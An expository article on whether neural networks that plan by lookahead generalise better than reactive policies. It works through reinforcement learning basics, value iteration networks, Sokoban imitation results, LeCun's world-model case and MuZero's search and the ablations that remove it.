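# Lookahead planning in neural networks, and whether it yields more general strategies than reactive policies

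## What planning and reacting mean in a neural network

Lookahead planning is a way of choosing actions in which a system works out what would follow from each option and compares the results before it acts. A typical chess program, for example, tries out sequences of moves on an internal board and plays the move with the best continuations. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes to a task. It can also choose without looking ahead, by turning a description of the situation directly into an action, much as a practised driver brakes at a red light. Engineers have built systems of both sorts and many hybrids. It is an open question whether systems that plan cope better with unfamiliar situations, although many researchers have assumed that they do. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) began *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep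 Reinforcement Learning* by remarking that researchers often think planning is necessary for careful reasoning and for generalisation, meaning success in situations that training did not contain.

### The basic terms

Most of this research uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the layout of a maze and the agent's position in it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving left. A *reward* is the number that follows an action and measures how well that action served the task.

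An agent is judged by its reward over time, usually measured as the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A *value function* estimates the return from a state if the agent follows a given policy. In the systems discussed here, neural networks usually compute both.

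A *world model* predicts the next state, or what matters about it, from a state and an action, and usually predicts the reward too. Moerland (2021), in *The Intersection of Planning and Learning*, defines a model as something that lets a program try an action, return to the same state and try another. A robot that has driven off a real table can't go back this way. A programmer can write a model of chess from the rules, but for most real tasks a network has to learn the model from experience. It often predicts a *latent state*, its internal numerical summary of a situation, rather than every pixel of the next image.

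The simplest thing to compute with a model is a *rollout*, one imagined sequence of actions and states. *Tree search* explores many branching sequences. In the version that Hamrick and colleagues describe, the search starts at the current state and follows promising branches until it reaches an untried action. The model predicts the resulting reward and state, and the search adds that state to the tree with an estimate of its value. It then passes the rewards and the estimate back along the path, updating the score of each action. After a fixed number of repetitions, the system favours the first move that the search visited most often. The value estimates let the search stop long before the end of the game.

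*Planning* means using a model of the world to simulate possible futures and choosing actions by comparing them. A *reactive policy* outputs an action directly, without explicitly simulating what would follow. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, compares them to psychologists' distinction between slow deliberation and fast, automatic judgement, and notes that an agent has use for both because many decisions have to be made in real time.

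### A choice between two moves

Suppose an agent has two moves. Move A gives a reward of 3 now and 0 on the next step, while move B gives 0 now and 10 on the next step. A greedy rule that compares only immediate rewards picks A. A planner that looks two steps ahead compares 3 with 10γ, where γ is the discount factor applied to the later reward, and picks B if γ is above 0.3.

A reactive policy can learn the same problem by trial and error or by copying the planner's answers. Either way, training raises the probability of B until the network outputs B whenever it receives this state. The trained policy chooses without comparing options, gets the same reward as the planner, and answers faster.

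Then someone moves the reward of 10 so that it comes after move A. Move A now gives a reward of 3 and then 10, and move B gives nothing. A planner whose model includes the change compares 3 + 10γ with 0 and switches to A without retraining. The reactive policy still chooses B because neither its input nor its weights have changed.

The planner succeeds because its model is up to date. With an out-of-date model, it would also pick B, even if it reasoned correctly from that model. The reactive policy can succeed too if a sign over each door shows the payoff behind it and training included cases with the 10 on either side. The network can then learn to choose by the sign. Both conditions are necessary, because if the signs always pointed to B during training, training would not teach the network to use them. The greedy rule, which picked the wrong move before, now picks the right one even though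 it still ignores the second step, so one correct choice reveals little about how a system made it.

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned much the same switch into a measurement. Their agent moved about a grid of 25 by 4 squares with an exit at each end. One exit paid 4 and the other 2, so from most squares the agent did best to head for the 4. Once it had learned this, the experimenters cut the 4 to 1 and let the agent train only in the area around that exit, behind a one-way passage that kept it from the rest of the grid. Then they started it from the middle. The question was whether news from one corner would change its behaviour everywhere else. In this kind of test the agent gets no explicit signal that the task has changed, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) makes clear; it has to pick up the change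 from the rewards it meets.

The score, called regret, measures how often the agent still misses the better exit, added up over the training steps. An agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it scored zero because it headed for the better exit from the start. Two standard methods without a model, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500. An agent with the same kind of model but a much weaker planning routine, which revised only the value of its current square at each step, scored about 1,700. So in this small world, a good model was not quite enough without thorough planning.

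These agents stored their models and values in tables, which makes a perfect model easy to learn. When van Seijen and colleagues ran a similar test on MuZero, DeepMind's planning system with a learned neural model, it adapted faster than Sarsa but far from immediately. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) later cautioned that although zero regret shows that a method adapts to local changes, the difference between a regret of 5,000 and one of 10,000 is little evidence of how either method uses a model.

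### Foresight as an effect, look-ahead as a mechanism

Before the 10 moved, the planner and the trained policy behaved identically, so anyone watching would have credited both with foresight, and in one sense correctly. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) separates two things that the word "planning" often conflates. Foresight is the effect of acting as if the future mattered, while look-ahead is a mechanism by which the system computes something about the future and uses the result to choose.

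A program can play with apparent foresight without looking ahead during the game. Suppose it uses a table that lists the best move for every possible position, like the tables chess programmers have computed for endings with few pieces. The program plays perfectly, and may give up material now for a win forty moves later, but it only looks up the current position and plays the listed move. The looking ahead happened earlier, when someone built the table.

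An opening book is a smaller table of the same kind. It lists good replies to the early moves of a chess game, which players and programs have worked out in advance. If the opponent plays a move that isn't in the book, a program that relies only on the book has no reply, while a program that searches can still look for one. Unfamiliar positions therefore reveal that a program relies on an opening book. A complete table covers every position in the game, so detecting one requires changing the rules or the goal, or inspecting how the program works.

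The line between planning and reacting is harder to draw for neural networks, because they do not store a separate row for each input. Training on many examples produces a function that also gives answers for inputs it has never received, and some of those answers are good. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to reproduce a planner's choices almost perfectly. Training a network to give a planner's answers in a single pass is called *amortised planning*. Such a network plans if we judge by behaviour, as Guez and colleagues chose to do, but if we judge by mechanism, the answer depends on what happens between input and output.

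Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take the other side. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They deliberately don't require a separate world model, so a network that nobody designed as a planner could still qualify. The lookup table and the opening book fail all three conditions. "Reactive" therefore describes how a system is built and leaves open what training may have produced inside it. *Learned look-ahead* means representations of future moves that arise inside a trained network and causally affect its present choice.

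### Planning at the moment of acting and planning during training

A system with an explicit model can use it at two times. In *decision-time planning*, the system runs the model when it has to act. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the planner unrolls the model from the current state, estimates the value of the available actions, picks one, and normally discards the estimates before starting again at the next state. In *background planning*, the system uses the model during training to generate imagined experience, which it uses to improve a stored policy or value function. To act, it only has to consult what it has stored.

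In the two-move example, a decision-time planner switches to A as soon as its model is right. A background planner with an equally good model keeps choosing B until it has replayed enough imagined moves to revise the stored answer. If its training is over, it never switches, and it is then a reactive policy even though it used planning during training.

Researchers differ on whether background methods count as planning. Moerland reserves "planning" for methods that build a solution around the current state and discard it afterwards, and classes pure background methods as model-based reinforcement learning. The practical difference is the same whichever term is used. Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time methods often adapt quickly to new scenarios but can perform poorly when rewards are distant, while background methods learn from less data than model-free methods but are similarly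 brittle in unfamiliar conditions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that decision-time planning adapts quickly only if the model is accurate. Many systems, including MuZero, combine decision-time and background planning, which makes it difficult to tell which one produced a good result.

### Kinds of generalisation

"Generalises better" can mean several things, and a system may generalise well in one sense but badly in another. Mazes make the differences easy to see.

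| Kind of test | What is new | Maze example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the same distribution | Individual cases that the experimenter kept out of training | The agent trains in one maze from most of its squares and starts the test from the remaining ones |
| Procedural generalisation | The layout or level, under the same rules and reward | A program generates fresh mazes of the same size, and the agent still has to reach the exit |
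| Task generalisation | The reward or the goal | The maze is familiar, but the reward now lies at a key in a side passage |
| Out-of-distribution cases | The range of situations | The agent trains on mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares and faces one of 40 by 40 |

The categories overlap. A 40-by-40 maze is both a new layout and out-of-distribution, and a new maze of the old size is also a held-out case if the same program generated the training mazes. Whether a case is out-of-distribution depends entirely on what training covered. The relocated 10 in the two-move example tests task generalisation, but it is an ordinary held-out case for a policy trained with informative signs.

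Experiments differ in which of these they measure. Guez and colleagues tested procedural generalisation by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles at random in every episode of their grid tasks, so that memorising an action for each picture would not work. The goal's position varied throughout training and the agent could see it, so a reactive policy could learn to respond to it, as it can to the signs over the doors. Hamrick and colleagues varied the number of mazes that an agent trained on, then tested it on new ones, some from the same distribution and some from a different one. Neither design changes what earns a reward after training, so neither directly tests a change in reward that the input does not show, which is where the planner's advantage was clearest in the two-move example.

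### Looking inside: probes and activation patching

Behaviour alone does not always show whether a network is looking ahead or using stored answers, so some researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes on its way to an output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from them. Suppose the fact is which way the agent will turn at the junction after next. The researcher runs the network on thousands of mazes, records the activations and the turn the agent later took, and trains the probe to predict the turn from the activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes a score for each possible turn by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results, then picks the turn with the highest score. If the probe does well on mazes it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the later turn.

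That could happen without any look-ahead in the network, since the probe itself may be computing the turn from information about the maze picture that remains in the activations. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw input and measured how much better the probes on the activations did.

Even a wide gap does not show that the network uses the information to choose its move, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its choice. A probe may be able to read the colour of the walls from the activations merely because the colour was in the picture. Future moves are especially easy to misinterpret because they correlate with the present one. If a step to the left nearly always leads into a corridor that bends right, a probe can predict "then right" from activations that encode "left", even if nothing in the network represents the second step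 itself.

*Activation patching* tests whether the information is used. The researcher chooses two inputs that call for different actions and that the network gets right. In the two-move problem, for example, a sign could show the 10 behind B in the first input and behind A in the second. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs the first input again, replacing only the activations in one part of the network with those from the second. If the output flips from B to A, that part carries information the choice depends on. If the output doesn't change, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may hold a copy of the information. Because these two inputs differ only in the later reward, a flip shows that information about that reward reaches the choice, but a network that had learned to follow the sign would flip too. Evidence for look-ahead requires patching something narrower, such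 as the representation of a particular future move.

Bush and colleagues used a related intervention. They added the directions their probes had learned to the agent's activations and checked whether the agent then carried out the plan those directions represented. As a control, they did the same with vectors from randomly initialised probes, because any large enough disturbance can change a network's behaviour.

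## Why planners are expected to generalise better, and the objections

The expectation that planners will cope better with unfamiliar situations rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The rules of a world are often simpler and more stable than the best behaviour in it.
2. A model of those rules, learned in some situations, stays accurate in new ones.
3. Search over the model then finds good actions in those new situations.
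4. A reactive policy trained on the same data does not.

Mazes illustrate why planners might generalise better than reactive policies. In every maze, a step moves the agent one square unless a wall is in the way. But the best move from a given square depends on the whole layout, and shifting a single wall can change it for dozens of squares. An agent that has learned the movement rule can use it to search for a route in a maze it has never seen, whereas one that has only learned which moves worked in earlier mazes seems to have less knowledge that applies there.

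Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, draw the same contrast in people. A system that simulates consequences can find good actions from states it has never encountered, while a model-free system needs past experience. Tasfi and Capretz (2018), in *Dynamic Planning Networks*, state that model-free policies often fail to generalise because they map states directly to actions.

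The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if the model is wrong in the new situation, search will find the wrong actions, and if the reactive policy also transfers, the planner has no advantage.

### Simple rules, complicated best behaviour

The clearest support for the first premise is mathematical. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a world with very simple rules and an extremely complicated best policy. The state is a number s between 0 and 1, written in binary, for example as 0.10110. Action 0 doubles s and drops any whole part, which discards the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. Action 1 does the same but also adds a tiny amount, 2^(−H), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever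 the first digit is 1, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1.

When H = 4, γ is 0.75, the tiny amount is 1/16 and the fee is about 0.21. From 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The results differ only in the fourth digit. The 1 that action 1 puts there reaches the front after three more shifts and earns a reward of 1. The discounted reward is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, which is more than the fee, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of the original state had been a 1, the shift alone would have put a 1 in fourth place, and adding 1/16 would have turned it into a 0 and carried a 1 to the third. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 if the fifth digit is 0 and action 0 if it is 1.

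A network that receives s as an ordinary number cannot read its digits directly. The fifth digit alternates between 0 and 1 over 32 equal intervals, so the policy has 32 pieces, where a piece is a stretch of the input over which a function follows one straight line. In general the policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about 2.1 million when H = 20, while the rules have at most three pieces for each action whatever the value of H.

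The number of pieces matters because many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a network with a single hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 of them. Dong and colleagues proved that even a policy earning 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. Planning reduces the number of pieces the network needs because the search supplies much of the complexity. If a planner looks k steps ahead and then consults a value function, the number of pieces that function needs falls by a factor of 2^k. With H = 20, ten steps of planning reduce the number of pieces from 2.1 million to 2,048.

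To check that such worlds are not rare exceptions, they also generated worlds at random, with rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. Of 1,000 fully random worlds, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one generated world, DQN, a standard method without a model, failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of planning with a learned model was enough to find one.

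The same paper contains the best objections. Rules can also be *more* complicated than the best behaviour, if the state includes things that are hard to predict but don't affect reward. A robot crossing a room doesn't need to predict what the television will show. Dong and colleagues also looked at more realistic simulated tasks, including a humanoid body and a robotic hand turning a cube, and found that a large enough network could represent a good value function in all of them. Planning reduced the experience needed on these tasks, but it added nothing once the model-free method had trained long enough.

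However, networks do not always learn what they can represent. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work indicating that depth makes networks far less complex in practice than theory allows, so a network may fail to learn a complicated policy that it could in principle represent. Even so, the theorem is only about fitting one world. It explains why rules can be easier to learn than behaviour, but whether they also transfer better depends on the remaining premises.

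### How far a learned model can be trusted

A model that predicts the next step almost correctly can still be badly wrong fifty steps ahead, a problem researchers call compounding error. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the rollout, then the chance that the rollout is still correct is about 90% after 5 steps (0.98⁵) and about 36% after 50 (0.98⁵⁰).

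It is generous to assume that a model's errors are independent, because the model takes its own last prediction as its next input. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling drones, explains that after one error the model is predicting from a state that has drifted off the true path. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step and the world multiplies any existing gap between the predicted and true states by a factor L. After n steps the gap is 0.01 × (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), a simple case of the growth formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If L is 1.1, the gap is about 0.06 after 5 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is 0.9, the gap never exceeds 0.1.

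So the same one-step accuracy can support long plans in one world and only short ones in another. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) examined simulated and real systems and found that long-range error depended more on the system's own dynamics than on any other factor studied, including data collection and model training. The binary world doubles every gap at each step, so an error of one millionth of the range grows to about half the range in 19 steps. A slightly wrong model would therefore quickly become useless in the world where the theoretical case for planning is strongest.

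Search can amplify the effect of model errors. A planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. If the model of a maze omits a wall, the shortest predicted route may well pass through that wall. Common remedies include keeping rollouts short, predicting latent states instead of raw observations, and training several models and using disagreement among them to detect unfamiliar states.

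Learned models do sometimes work in a new setting. *SkyJEPA* trained a latent model entirely in simulation, then used it with a planner to fly real quadrotors outdoors without further training. The simulated conditions varied at random, though, so the model had already trained on a wide range of them.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that the diversity of the training data limits how well any system can generalise in the physical world, and that a better architecture only helps it approach that limit. The paper offers this as a starting premise, not a finding, but it is a serious challenge to the argument for planning. If it is right, a planner trained on narrow data has the same ceiling as a reactive policy trained on the same data. The paper also disputes that the rules stay the same, since physical systems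 keep changing and the rare faults that matter most may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

### What search depends on

Even with a perfect model, a planner has too many possible futures to examine. A choice of four actions at each of 20 steps gives 4²⁰ possible sequences, more than a trillion. Planners therefore stop early and estimate the rest. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory of human planning called "plan-until-habit", in which a person searches to some depth and then relies on habitual values that summarise past experience. Artificial planners with a learned value function do much the same.

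Those values come from the training situations and may not suit the new one. Suppose the exit of a maze is 40 steps away and the planner looks ten steps ahead. None of its imagined routes reaches the exit, so its choice depends entirely on the values it assigns to the squares where they end. If the exits in training were always on the right, it may assign higher values to squares on the right, even if its model of the walls is accurate. Looking further ahead makes the planner less dependent on its values but gives errors in its model more steps to compound. Hamrick and colleagues found a form of this trade-off in MuZero.

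### Do reactive policies fail to transfer?

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, gave the last premise its best-known early support. Value iteration is a classical planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of every state:

V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_old(s′)]

Here R is the reward and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. On a map, high values start at the goal and spread outwards one square at a time, until the agent can reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

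Ordinary network parts can do this calculation. A convolutional layer, standard in image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every point of a picture, so it can compute the sum for every square at once. Taking the largest result across actions completes the update. A value iteration network (VIN) repeats these two operations many times, and a small reactive network then turns the values near the agent into a move. During training, the VIN learns the rewards and the effects of moves to use in this built-in calculation.

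VINs and two reactive networks learned to copy shortest paths on random grids, and were then tested on grids they had not seen. The reactive networks were a conventional convolutional network (CNN) and a fully convolutional network (FCN), a design for labelling every pixel of an image. The percentages show how often each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid size | VIN | CNN | FCN |
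|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The gap grew with the size of the grid, although the networks were about equally good at predicting single moves. On the largest grids the VIN got 11% of them wrong, compared with 13% for the CNN and 9% for the FCN, but the VIN's mistakes fell at points where they did little harm. Depth alone did not explain the VIN's advantage. When Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition its own weights, the network kept its depth but no longer had to reuse one calculation. Success on 16-by-16 grids dropped from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it dropped from 98.2% to 91.9%.

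The benefit was much smaller when the task was to find a page by following links on a children's edition of Wikipedia. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a reactive policy on 1,025. Starting from random pages, where an agent might first have to go back up the tree of categories, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the reactive policy on 304.

In a footnote, Tamar and colleagues concede that a reactive policy could learn to handle every task given enough data and a rich enough network. They claim that a network with a built-in planning computation needs less data. Ishida adds that a VIN can plan on a new map only if observations and the local effects of moves resemble those in training.

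Two of the VIN's designers, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel, soon helped to produce evidence against the expectation that planners generalise better. Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017) studied Sokoban in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. They ran a conventional planner on 9,000 layouts, with five different starts and goals for each, and trained a network to imitate the resulting 45,000 solutions. The network then played without searching, which is a form of amortised planning.

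Their best network solved 97% of new 9-by-9 puzzles with one box and 87% of those with two. It avoided dead ends many moves ahead, and its most common failure was going round in circles. Success depended on the design, and shallow networks failed. The best network had 14 layers, received the puzzle again at every layer, and learned to predict the length of the solution as well as the next move.

These results refute the strong form of the premise, because a reactive policy did transfer to new layouts. But planning still contributed. A planner produced all the training examples. For larger levels, Groshev and colleagues used the network's estimates of solution length to guide a search, which then examined about a tenth as many states as it did with conventional guidance. They also gave the puzzle as input to every layer, hoping the network would learn something like a planning algorithm. If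 it did, a policy designed to be reactive was doing something like planning internally.

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, questioned whether the VIN's advantage came from value iteration. They replaced its update with an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent unit that learns what to keep and what to overwrite. On 15-by-15 mazes with moves in four directions, the LSTM version found optimal paths from 99.2% of squares after training on 25,000 mazes, compared with 93.9% for the VIN. After training on 10,000 mazes, the figures were 97.8% and 90.3%. The VIN did relatively worse with less data, whereas it should have done relatively better if its built-in planning rule helped generalisation. Lee and colleagues allow that the VIN may simply be hard to train. Their own network also repeats a local calculation across the map, so the result is stronger evidence against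 the specific formula than against step-by-step computation.

Others kept the formula but added more layers, because information about a distant goal takes many repetitions to arrive. One successor had up to 300 layers, and *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) raised that to 5000.

How a system learns can matter as much as whether it plans. On a box-pushing game with random layouts, Tasfi and Capretz found that their planner averaged a reward of 6.99 late in training, against 5.62 for A2C, the model-free method on which they based its training. TreeQN, a planner based on DQN, scored 5.08, against 3.96 for plain DQN. Each planner outscored its reactive counterpart, but A2C also outscored TreeQN.

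### Who makes the argument now

The most prominent advocate of planners today is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) contrasted reactive systems with planners. He classes agents built on large language models as reactive and says they cannot imagine the effects of their actions. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, so generalisation is central to his case.

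He even advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which a planner searches over a limited sequence of future actions and replans as events unfold. He would keep reinforcement learning for correcting the world model or the value estimates when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

His proposed design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), responds to some of the objections. It predicts latent states, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the television in the corner. He also wants models at several levels, with the higher ones making longer and coarser predictions. In his example, a traveller going from a New York office to Paris first plans to reach the airport, then works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. If each coarse prediction covered ten steps and was still 98% accurate, a 50-step plan would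 need five predictions and would be right about 90% of the time instead of 36%. The difficult part is getting networks to learn coarse predictions that accurate, if they can.

As evidence, LeCun often compares machines with people. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without being trained to do it. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, but said that most information in the real world is much less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). A month earlier in Paris, he said that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

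The comparisons show how far robots lag behind people, but they don't show that planning is the reason. The gap could also come from differences in data, as LeCun's own slides suggest. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a large language model, and the child's data come from the physical world. That fits the Shanghai team's view that varied experience matters most. The team also wants world models, but thinks LeCun is too quick to dismiss models that reconstruct what they observe, since a poor reconstruction shows what the latent state has lost. A fairer test of LeCun's case would give a planner and a reactive policy the same data, as Sobal and colleagues did in their maze experiments.

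## How MuZero plans with a learned model, and what removing the planning costs

DeepMind's MuZero allows something close to that test, because experimenters can switch off parts of its planning without changing the rest of the system. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described its predecessors in *MuZero* (2020). AlphaGo defeated human players at Go in 2016, and two years later AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch. AlphaZero searched using the exact rules of each game, which its programmers supplied, whereas MuZero learns the model it searches with. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games. It also beat R2D2, then the best method without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

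### The parts of the model

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks that train together:

- The *encoder* (the paper's "representation function") turns recent observations, such as the last few video frames, into a latent state: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: r, s′ = g(s, a).
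- The *prediction function* takes any latent state and outputs a policy and a value: p, v = f(s). The policy is a probability for each action.

To imagine three moves ahead, MuZero runs the encoder once and the dynamics function three times, feeding each latent state into the next step.

MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so its latent states don't have to resemble the screen or the board. Researchers call a model that predicts the correct values *value-equivalent*. Such a model can leave out irrelevant details, such as a television in the corner of a room. This could become a handicap if the reward changes, because the new task may depend on details the model left out.

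### How the search chooses what to examine

Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation adds one new state to the search tree. At every state on the way there, it takes the action with the highest score. In the form that Hamrick and colleagues give, the score is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average return simulations have found after action a, P(a) is the probability the policy gives it (its *prior*), and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" counts the visits to all actions from that state. The value of c is 1.25 plus a term that grows slowly and is still below 0.003 after 50 simulations.

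Q(a) is higher for actions that have turned out well. The rest of the formula adds a bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to an action shrinks its bonus and slightly raises the bonus for the others.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Its policy gives left a prior of 0.8 and right 0.2, but left is worth 0.3 and right 0.7, so the policy prefers the worse move. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every simulation returns the true value, an unvisited move has a Q of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher prior.

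| Simulation | Earlier visits (left, right) | Score of left | Score of right | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Left |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Left |
| 7 | 6, 0 | 0.65 | 0.61 | Left |
| 8 | 7, 0 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Right |
| 9 | 7, 1 | 0.65 | 1.05 | Right |
| 17 | 7, 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Left |

The search first tries the right-hand move in the eighth simulation. By then the score of left has fallen to 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √7/8 = 0.63, while the score of right has risen to 1.25 × 0.2 × √7 = 0.66. Once the search finds the value of 0.7 on the right, that move gets most of the visits. After 50 simulations, left has 15 visits and right has 35.

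The result depends heavily on the prior. If the policy had given right a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the search would not have tried it until the 55th simulation, which is more simulations than MuZero runs per move in Atari. MuZero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the priors at the root of the tree. It also rescales the values in the tree to between 0 and 1. The example leaves out both steps.

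In the example each move led straight to a known value. In a real tree, a simulation ends at a new state several moves deep, and the search has to pass the result back to every action on the path. For an action that lies ℓ steps before the new state, the simulated return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(ℓ−1)r_ℓ + γ^ℓ v

where the r's are the predicted rewards along the path and v is the predicted value of the new state. Take a path of two moves with rewards of 0 and 1, a final value of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 for the later move and 0 + 0.9 × 1.45 = 1.305 for the opening one. If the opening move had three earlier visits averaging 1.0, its Q rises to (3 × 1.0 + 1.305)/4, or about 1.08. For Go, Hamrick and colleagues set γ to −1, so that whatever is good for one player counts against the other.

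### Search as a teacher

When the simulations are over, MuZero picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts or to a sharpened version of them. It also stores the visit proportions as the training target for the policy network. In the example, the network gave 80% to left and 20% to right, and training now moves it towards the search's 30% and 70%. The policy's part of the training error, measured by cross-entropy, is 1.19 for the old probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network matches the search.

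Suppose the network matches that target, and the agent meets the same choice again. A new search with priors of 0.3 and 0.7 gives left 4 visits and right 46, which raises the target for right to 92%. After two rounds, the network would nearly always go right without any search. Researchers call this loop *expert iteration*. The search is the expert, the network learns to imitate it, and the improved network guides a better search. Each round is a case of amortised planning. AlphaZero trains in the same way, except that its search uses the true rules.

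The other two predictions have targets as well. MuZero takes a stretch of stored play, encodes the situation at its start, and runs the dynamics function along the five actions that the agent really took next. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the observed reward. In board games, the value target is the final result (−1, 0 or 1). In Atari, it is the reward received over the next n steps plus the discounted value that the search estimated at the end of those steps. One loss trains all three functions, so the dynamics function improves only to the extent that its latent states help predict rewards, values and policies. A variant called MuZero Reanalyse reruns the search on old games with the latest network to produce fresh targets without new play.

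Search may add little once the network has been trained on the results of many earlier searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this in Atari, where the trained policy played well without search, and extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. In Go, however, MuZero's play kept improving with more search time, up to ten seconds a move, although its searches in training had taken about a tenth of a second.

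Another version of MuZero, trained on Ms. Pacman with an ordinary Q-learning loss and no search, learned more slowly than the original and reached a much lower final score. The experiment replaced the training targets and removed the search at the same time, so it doesn't show which change made performance worse.

### Removing one use of search at a time

Hamrick and colleagues studied the role of search in MuZero more carefully. Full MuZero uses search to set the training targets, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves at test time. They trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated bodies (a double pendulum called Acrobot, a running cheetah and a standing humanoid). They rescaled the scores so that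 0% was an untrained agent's score and 100% was full MuZero's.

| Training targets | Moves during training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the model | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| One step of the model | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

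Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. An agent that searched throughout training but acted as a reactive policy at test time, without search, scored 90.3%. The weakest version scored 46.7%, but it still used the model to look one step ahead when setting its targets, so MuZero would probably score lower with no model at all.

The effect of removing search at test time varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. It did not lower the score in Hero, but it reduced the score in Acrobot to 32.6% of full MuZero's. In Go, the win rate against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, the agent solved 85% of the puzzles without search and 97% with it.

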